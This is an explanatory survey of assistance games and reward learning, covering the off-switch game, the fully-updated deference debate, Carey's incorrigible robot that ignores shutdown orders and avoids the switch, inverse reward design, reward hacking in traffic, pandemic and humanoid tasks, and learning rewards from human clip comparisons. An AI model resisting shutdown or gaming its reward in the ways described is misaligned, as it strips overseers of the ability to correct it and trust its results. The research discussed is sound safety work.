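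Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the example, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9 at 99% confidence, and the two are equal at 100%.

When waiting has so small an advantage, a little human error is enough to reverse the result. Suppose the human judges correctly 90% of the time, which the Boltzmann rule gives for these stakes when β is about 0.22. A robot that is 60% confident that its action is good should still wait, since waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. A robot that is 99% confident should act without consulting her, since waiting is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.8. In this example, the robot should wait only while its confidence is below her accuracy.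 Sometimes we would want a robot to bypass a human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

A designer could make the robot defer more often by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In the paper's simulations, this added uncertainty reduced the value the robot produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot with too much uncertainty would be too inefficient to be useful.

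### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. This possibility is the basis for the objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the problem of "fully updated deference".

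*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI whose prior allows only one kind of human goal, a universe full of paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. Once they tell it the colour, it has no further reason to let them switch it off.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, replied that this could happen only if the designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. He said an AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He argued that even if the prior left out the true reward, optimizing a reward that differed from it by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can be long before it is certain,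 and that it can foresee that moment and resist shutdown beforehand. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on a reward far from human values. Neither disputes the off-switch theorem, but they disagree about whether a prior can be good enough for the theorem to matter.

Hadfield-Menell conceded part of this to Filan in 2021. He said that a system does not need an off switch if its designers have set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty is gone, and that there will always be more to learn if preferences drift. He thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become perfectly rational maximisers. He also called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and did not think that building current systems as solutions to them would meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

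### Errors in the robot's model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a repeated version of the game. In each round, the human orders one of ten actions, and the robot infers her preference weights from all her orders so far and may choose a different action. With a correct model, the ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better, but only by disobeying some of her orders.

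Missing features can turn this advantage into a loss. Suppose a robot taxi records only time and tolls, and three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and cost £1, £2 and £3. The middle route is halfway between the others on both features, so no weighting of time and tolls makes it better than both. If a passenger orders it because it runs along the coast, the taxi will never infer that she prefers it. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too much and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

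Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few, and propose a test for missing ones. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been its only evidence. If it often would not have, its features are probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. This test improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

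Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of a programming error that learning cannot correct. One path is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe alternative is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of robots, a sign error changes the first value to 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error prefers that path whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These cases subtract 2.5 from her expected total, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, that total is negative whatever strategy she uses.

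If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can direct the robot to the safe path and switch it off if it goes the other way. This has a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Carey also shows how a robot could pass the ten-round test and still fail. If its software records two different actions as one, it can predict the human's orders perfectly and then always carry out the worse action. He calls for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

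Hadfield-Menell told Filan that how a system should defer depends on how well its designers have identified the relevant features. A self-driving car might reasonably weigh its passenger's orders against its own estimate. Where the designers are less sure of the features, the system should simply obey, at least for a long initial period. This relies on the designers to judge their own model, but in Carey's example they do not know that it contains an error.

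The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot may know that a backup has finished and a disk is safe to wipe. If the human doesn't know about the backup, she may sensibly stop the robot.

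### Towards larger games

For years researchers solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals on a small grid. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero* that larger games are hard because planning under uncertainty about the reward is computationally intractable in general, and because the assistant needs an accurate model of how people respond to it. Ordinary training from human ratings does not require such a model.

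Their own game is set in the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block scores +1 and each incorrect one −1.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, barely helped. Early in training, most of its changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search based on the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

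The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an expert helper. They created a simulated builder by combining imitation of these people with planning, then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of the expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
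| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others by itself. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work on a much larger scale. But the researchers trained the assistant with a fixed model of the builder, so they solved for how the robot should act and not for how the human should teach it. They suggest a similar method for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant has completed it, but they had not tried it.

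Two papers from July 2026 return to the human's half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. After two blocks, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second can continue at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She places a block at the side. Plain IRL gives this move a probability of 1 under the first shape and ½ under the second, so the robot's belief in the first shape rises only to

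0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

The robot then completes the wrong shape, and a block on top would have made it even more certain of that shape. A robot that expects the human to teach it reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have built upwards to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning solves the game if every goal has an action that can identify it in this way, though many tasks do not meet that condition.

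*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers many short rounds in which the human's preference can change each time. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper gives algorithms that still run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the human and assistant using them earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP equals NP, and most computer scientists believe these two classes of problems are different. The 63% guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and that algorithm must change her signals rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

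## Treating a written reward as evidence (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017)

In a cooperative game, the robot can learn from anything the human does, including writing a reward function. A robot normally takes the reward function an engineer writes as the definition of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat it as evidence of what the engineer wants. In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and for staying off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered, and her software gives lava an arbitrary reward. A robot that maximises this reward may drive into the lava.

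Alice's reward worked in the places she had in mind when she wrote it, so it is good evidence about how she wants the robot to behave there but poor evidence about anything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and the robot likewise considers which other rewards Alice could have written.

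### The design problem and its inverse

The starting point is the *reward design problem*, which Satinder Singh and colleagues had formulated in 2010. It has four parts:

⟨r*, M̃, R̃, π(ξ | r̃, M̃)⟩

Here r* is the true reward, M̃ is the training environment (an MDP without a reward), and R̃ is the set of proxy rewards the designer could write. π is the designer's model of the robot, which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ if she writes the proxy r̃. She wants a proxy that makes the robot's behaviour in M̃ score highly on r*. Singh and colleagues were interested in robots of limited ability, which can do better with a reward that differs from the true one, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were interested in designers of limited ability.

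*Inverse reward design* (IRD) is the problem of inferring r* from the proxy the designer wrote, given the other parts and a space of possible true rewards. Both rewards are weighted sums of features, with weights w̃ for the proxy and w for the true reward. Let φ̃ be the feature totals that the robot collects on average in training when it follows the proxy. The model of the designer is then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

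The product w·φ̃ is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The model of the designer's choice is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the options are reward functions, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing them.

Suppose that Alice's only training map offers two routes to the target. The dirt path takes six steps, and a shortcut takes four, three of them on grass. Each step costs 1. Alice can set the extra penalty for a grass cell to 0 or 5. She chooses 5, and the robot takes the path. Now consider three possible values of the true penalty: 0, 1 and 5. The path is worth −6 in every case, while the shortcut is worth −4, −7 or −19. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would choose 5 is

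- true penalty 0: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12
- true penalty 1: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.73
- true penalty 5: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁹) ≈ 1.00

If the three values were equally likely beforehand, their posterior probabilities are 6%, 40% and 54%. A literal robot would assign 100% to a penalty of 5. The IRD robot infers only that grass is probably bad enough to justify two extra steps. The difference matters on a map where avoiding three cells of grass takes ten extra steps, because the detour is worthwhile if the penalty is 5 but not if it is 1.

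### The normalising constant

The numerator is e⁻⁶ in all three cases, since the path crosses no grass. Everything the robot learned came from the denominator, which includes what would have happened under the proxy Alice did not write. In general this denominator is

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β × w·φ̃) dw̃

where the integral covers every proxy she could have written. With continuous weights there are infinitely many, and the robot must solve a planning problem to find φ̃ for each one. The other constant in Bayes' rule, which adds up the candidate true rewards, does not depend on w, so sampling methods can ignore it. The two are easy to confuse. In NIPS's *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the conference's page of reviews for the paper, one reviewer objected that the integral should run over true rewards, and raised the paper's score once the researchers had clarified the section.

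Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. They found that adding the candidate w itself to the sample helped, presumably because a proxy equal to the true reward produces some of the best behaviour available and a small sample could easily miss that proxy.

The other approximation adds up trajectories instead of proxies:

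P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / (Σ_ξ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This is the posterior from maximum entropy IRL after β demonstrations with average feature totals φ̃. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot assumes she is better at designing rewards. In the grass example, this posterior matches the exact one when β = 1. When β = 2, it gives the penalty of 1 a probability of 35%, compared with 46% under the exact posterior.

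### One cell of lava

The training map contains no lava, so the robot's lava total there is zero under every proxy. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and throughout the denominator, and its posterior is the same as its prior, as long as the prior does not link it to the other weights. This is true whatever number Alice wrote for lava. Even if she had foreseen the danger and written −10, the robot would ignore it unless she had also added lava to the training map.

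Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. A shortcut across one cell of lava earns 3 more reward than the way round, not counting the lava itself.

| Weight on lava | Value of the shortcut | Value of the way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7 | 0 |
| 0 | +3 | 0 |
| +10 | +13 | 0 |
| Average | +3 | 0 |
| Worst case | −7 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Bayesian IRL plans this way, which is the best choice if the prior is right. A robot that maximises the worst-case reward goes round the lava. The designer could also make the first robot go round by using a more pessimistic prior. If the prior gave a weight of −10 a probability of 60% and each of the other two weights 20%, the shortcut would be worth −1 on average.

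Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning. They draw sample weights wᵢ from the posterior and pick the trajectory

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The result depends on what counts as zero. Suppose action A is better than action B by 5 under one sample and worse by 1 under another. If B is set to 0 under both samples, A's worst case is −1 and the robot chooses B. If A is set to 0 instead, B's worst case is −5 and the robot chooses A. The researchers tried three ways of setting the zero point, and using the average feature totals from training worked best. With that choice, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure.

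Inverse Reward Design also reports better results from taking the worst case separately at each step. A minimum over the whole trajectory is reliable only if a single sample contains the worst plausible weight for every type of terrain. With separate minimums, different samples can supply the worst case at different steps.

### Lavaland

The experiments used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted how often the robot's trajectory touched lava, and compared both versions of IRD with a robot that maximised the proxy literally.

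The first version tested side effects. The robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but lava appeared only in the test maps. The second version tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, each with three features, for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test maps lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. A literal robot that relied on the wrong sensor could head for the lava. Weights on either sensor explain the training behaviour equally well, so the IRD robot went to a target that both sensors detected. It entered lava less often than the literal robot in both versions.

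These versions were easy in some respects. The researchers drew the proxies at random instead of asking anyone to write them, and they chose the planning settings by comparing options on the same two versions. The robot also had exactly the features it needed.

In the two harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that differed by terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings from the three safe terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached the rewards to its outputs.

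With rewards fitted to the raw readings, IRD again avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. Many weights fit the safe terrains but disagree about lava, so the worst-case reward for lava is low even though the robot has no concept of lava. With the classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier must give each lava cell one of its familiar labels, and it has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell a target. IRD also has to fit a linear reward on the readings to behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, and the fit is poor.

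### Gold and other limits

A robot that avoids whatever it has not seen will also avoid good things. If the unfamiliar cell in the example held a pot of gold, the robot would start with the same three weights and still go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot use its posterior to ask the designer questions. They list other limits. The method has to solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex environments. It assumes linear rewards, and its prior must include a reward close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would fit. The model also treats the designer's errors as independent, but real designers may repeat the same mistake.

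The NIPS reviewers liked the idea but thought the experiments were simple. One wanted a realistic task with a reward supplied by a person, and another asked how to choose the prior, which determines the result in the lava example. A third asked whether the method needs the maximum entropy assumption when the designer has already supplied a reward.

A follow-up study by some of the same researchers addressed two of these points. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one reward for all of them. Each is evidence about a common true reward, so the likelihoods multiply:

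P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

They assumed that the robot follows the single best trajectory for each proxy, so the maximum entropy assumption is not essential.

In one experiment, 30 people used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, and the researchers tested those rewards on 100 new maps. In another, people set rewards for a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. On average, setting a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than setting a single joint reward for all of them, and the separate rewards lost 69.8% less true reward in new environments. In further tests, the advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

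However, the researchers showed participants the path that the true reward produces and asked for a reward that would reproduce it, so the participants were not expressing their own wishes. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the posterior, so their results do not show whether worst-case planning helps with rewards that people write.

### Asking the designer to choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) took up the suggestion that the robot should ask questions. Its example is a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she gives price a weight of −1, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a weight of −5 for stops, and it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wanted. Alice is satisfied and doesn't notice that she hasn't given overnight flights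 a weight. Next time, the program buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

Plain IRD cannot prevent this, because her reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best one in training. The active method asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would buy the $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than the best option alone. With ten proxies, a perfect designer's favourite is one of ten possible answers, while enough questions about pairs reveal her full ranking, one of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

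The program asks Alice the question whose answer should, on average, reveal the most about the true reward. A question can offer her a short list of rewards to choose from, or ask her to set the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues tested both types of question on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. Even randomly chosen short lists led to better decisions than plain IRD after as few as five questions, and carefully chosen lists did better still.

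The method could also infer a true reward that included products of features, although Alice saw only linear rewards. When the researchers built in the false assumption that the true reward was linear, the posterior became narrow but the robot still chose badly. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't show that the robot has found the true reward.

The answers came from a simulated Alice who followed the Boltzmann rule with the same β that the program assumed. The training list included overnight flights, so Alice could choose between them and other flights. But the method still cannot learn how she feels about lava, because no question about a map without lava can reveal it. Mindermann and colleagues suggest letting the program design new training environments as well.

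### Proxies that fail in training

IRD assumes that the designer's reward worked reasonably well in training. That assumption fails for the boat race, where the agent went round in circles in the same game it was trained on. Treating the score as a set of imagined demonstrations would suggest that the researchers wanted the boat to circle.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that none of their four test environments meets this assumption. In one, the proxy is the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the automated cars learn to block a slip road so nobody else can join. In another, the proxy for pandemic policy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place when infections are low.

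Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. It collects comparisons between the agent's behaviour under the current reward and a reference policy's. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, training tends to lower the reward for the worse trajectory rather than raise it for the better one, on the assumption that most faulty proxies set rewards too high. In all four environments, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, though the comparisons came from a simulated judge. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also starts from a prior reward, which may come from a person, a language model or IRL. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the agent's updates during training where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

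### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write many of the rewards in robotics research. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes two early systems. Text2Reward turns a description of the environment into reward code and revises it when people comment on the result. Eureka writes several candidate rewards, trains a policy on each, and revises them using statistics from training. According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards from such systems match or surpass those written by experts.

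Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that training with these rewards often achieves the stated goal in the wrong way. In one task, a simulated humanoid was supposed to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target, but under Eureka's reward it threw the package there. Eureka receives only numbers from training, and throwing the package can produce much the same numbers as pushing it.

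Their own system uses GPT-5 to watch videos of each trained policy, describe what went wrong and rewrite the reward. In the package task, the humanoid first pushed with its torso. The revised reward counted forward movement only while both hands touched the box. The table shows averages for 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
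|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Both automated methods clearly beat the human-written rewards that came with the benchmarks. But the scores for following instructions came from another language model, GPT-4.1, and such judges can miss a lot. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also uses a video model to improve rewards, and reports its ratings alongside measurements from the simulator. For a robot dog told to trot, the video model gave an earlier system, Language2Reward, 4.61 out of 5 and ROOT 4.67, but their measured scores were 9.8% and 86.8%. The measured score multiplies survival, speed, footwork and smoothness, so a single failure can bring it close to zero. Human judges modestly preferred ROOT's behaviour, choosing it in 51–63%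 of comparisons.

*RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea behind IRD, because it treats machine-written rewards as hypotheses. It trains copies of a partly trained policy briefly, each on a different candidate reward, and compares the results on a common measure of the task. Early in training the rankings are unreliable, because a weak policy rarely reaches the states where the candidates differ. In a task with a robot arm and a cabinet, training on the final reward from the start gave a success rate of 2.2%. A short warm-up on an easier reward raised this to 16.3%, while a warm-up twice as long gave only 8.9%. The best schedule varied between sets of candidates. The method needs a trustworthy measure of success to compare the candidates, and Alice had no such measure for lava.

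Language models also write rewards for training other language models. In *RLAR* (2026), a coding agent writes small programs that check an answer for forbidden words, consistent units, length or a keyword. Like points in the boat race, a keyword is easy to count, and a model can include it without answering the question.

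## Learning a reward from comparisons of clips (Christiano et al., 2017)

A person who wants a swarm of small robots to move together can't easily write a reward for each robot, because she can describe the aim only for the whole group. She also can't demonstrate the task by acting as one of the robots, but she can watch two attempts and tell which was better. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) started from this problem. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the same kind of judgement to train neural networks on video games and simulated robots.

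### Learning from rankings before 2017

In the 2011 method, a robot attempts the task, an expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to plan its next attempt. The robot has no simulator and no hand-written features, such as the distance to an obstacle, so the program groups similar sensor and motor readings into states and describes each attempt by the fraction of time the robot spends in each state. An attempt's score is a weighted sum of these fractions. The program looks for weights that score higher-ranked attempts above lower-ranked ones by a clear margin.

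A state that no robot has visited gets a weight of zero, so the score alone gives the robot no reason to explore. The same researchers' next method, *APRIL* (2012), considers all the weights w that are consistent with the rankings so far. If u is the list of time fractions for an attempt, the value of showing the expert a new attempt is the average, over those weights, of

max(w·u_new, w·u_best)

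Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and the best attempt so far is worth 5 under both. A cautious new attempt worth 5.2 under both has a value of 5.2. A risky one worth 9 under the first set and 0 under the second has a value of (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because the expert can reject it and keep the earlier attempt if the second set is correct. The method therefore shows her the risky attempt.

Computing this average exactly is intractable, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it. They tested the method on the mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets the dose of a drug each month. In both tasks it caught up with Abbeel and Ng's method after about 15 rankings, even though theirs started with an expert demonstration. However, the rankings came from a program that followed a fixed rule and never made a mistake.

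Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare pairs of short clips that begin in the same state, rather than whole attempts. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do, with more errors when the two clips are about equally close. Their program keeps a posterior over target policies and can ask the question that should change the posterior most. On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions this way hardly helped on two of the other three tasks. One was the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, where 25 random questions were enough. The expert was again a program, and the method needs a simulator that can start both clips from any chosen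 state.

### Acting, asking and fitting

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach the agents in a practical amount of time. A deep reinforcement learning agent can need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch in full and give feedback on by pressing a key, as TAMER's trainers did. Like TAMER, the 2017 method trains a model of human judgement. However, its agent is trained to maximise the total predicted reward over time, and people judge only a small part of its behaviour.

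Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The system trains the reward model to predict these answers, leaving out any pair the person couldn't judge.

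The first process sends clips to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends an updated reward model back to the first. The two clips in a comparison usually start in different states, so the method doesn't need a simulator that can be reset to any chosen state.

For the benchmark tasks, contractors compared the clips using short written instructions. They were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before judging clips of a video game, they played the game for five minutes. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, they were to rate staying at a medium distance throughout above being near for a while and far for a while. The researchers had thus already put much of the specification into words, and the contractors applied it to the clips.

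### The comparison loss

Let r̂ be the reward that the model predicts for a single step. The score of a clip is the sum of r̂ over its steps. The Boltzmann rule for two options, which is the Bradley–Terry rule, then gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P(1) = exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ in clip 2)]

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers:

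loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1) + μ₂ log P(2)]

where the outer sum covers all the comparisons. If the person prefers clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are ½.

Suppose that the model predicts totals of 2 and 1. The formula gives clip 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.708

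If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is −log 0.708 ≈ 0.35. If the person prefers clip 2, it is −log 0.292 ≈ 1.23. Training therefore widens the gap between the predicted totals in the first case and narrows or reverses it in the second.

The 10% allowance matters most when the model is confident. If the predicted totals are 10 and 0 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is about 3 with the allowance and about 10 without it, which is nearly 30 times the loss in the first case. People sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is, but the plain Boltzmann rule implies that such mistakes disappear when the difference is large enough.

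A single answer compares only the clips' total rewards, so it can't show which moment in a clip was good. The network has to learn this from many comparisons. In a tennis-like game, for example, the moment the paddle meets the ball should appear more often in preferred clips than in rejected ones. The answers also don't determine the zero point of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally. The researchers therefore shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero and give them a fixed spread before the agent uses them. Researchers later used essentially the same loss to train language models.

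### Three reward models and the choice of questions

The system trains an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The agent's reward is the average of their normalised predictions.

The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips to show the human. The system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three models' predictions vary most. Suppose the models give the first clip of one pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, and the first clip of another pair 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.5, but the system chooses the first pair. At least one model must be badly wrong about it, whereas all three rate the clips in the second pair as equally good.

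The first questions show clips from an untrained agent. The system asks questions less often as training continues. For the video games, it trains the reward models on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that recent behaviour carries enough weight.

### Robots and video games

The first experiments used tasks with known rewards, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. For comparison, they trained other agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

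On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although training was less stable. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or less than an hour in total. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes the task easier to learn. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except for a robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task told people to prefer a robot standing upright, which helped the agent more than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

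The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers covered the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't read it. The table compares agents trained on the program's answers with agents trained on the score.

| Game | Result with the program's answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to training on the score, with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually came close, but learned more slowly |
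| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never matched it, but improved substantially |
| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as did the agent trained on the score |

Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of comparisons answered by a program, or slightly worse. The researchers mention human error, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of their work as possible reasons for the worse results.

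Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on human answers never learned to finish the first level. The researchers think that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely discovers what earns points. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score with the same algorithm. It did only about as well as an agent trained on the score with another algorithm, DQN.

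The researchers then taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. DeepMind (2017) gave the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach, but the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for all three behaviours. They could judge the results only by watching, because they had no true reward to measure them against. The backflip is still good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write down, because nobody had demonstrated the movement to the robot.

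Human time was no longer the main obstacle. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run cost about $25. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Earlier projects had asked experts to rank whole trajectories, but the 2017 experiments used short clips. As a result, they used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's later work but less than ten times as much human time.

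### Endless rallies in Pong

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using the program's answers rather than human ones. In one test, they collected all the answers at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, where each player uses a paddle to knock a ball past the other, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. Its rallies repeated the same sequence of movements indefinitely.

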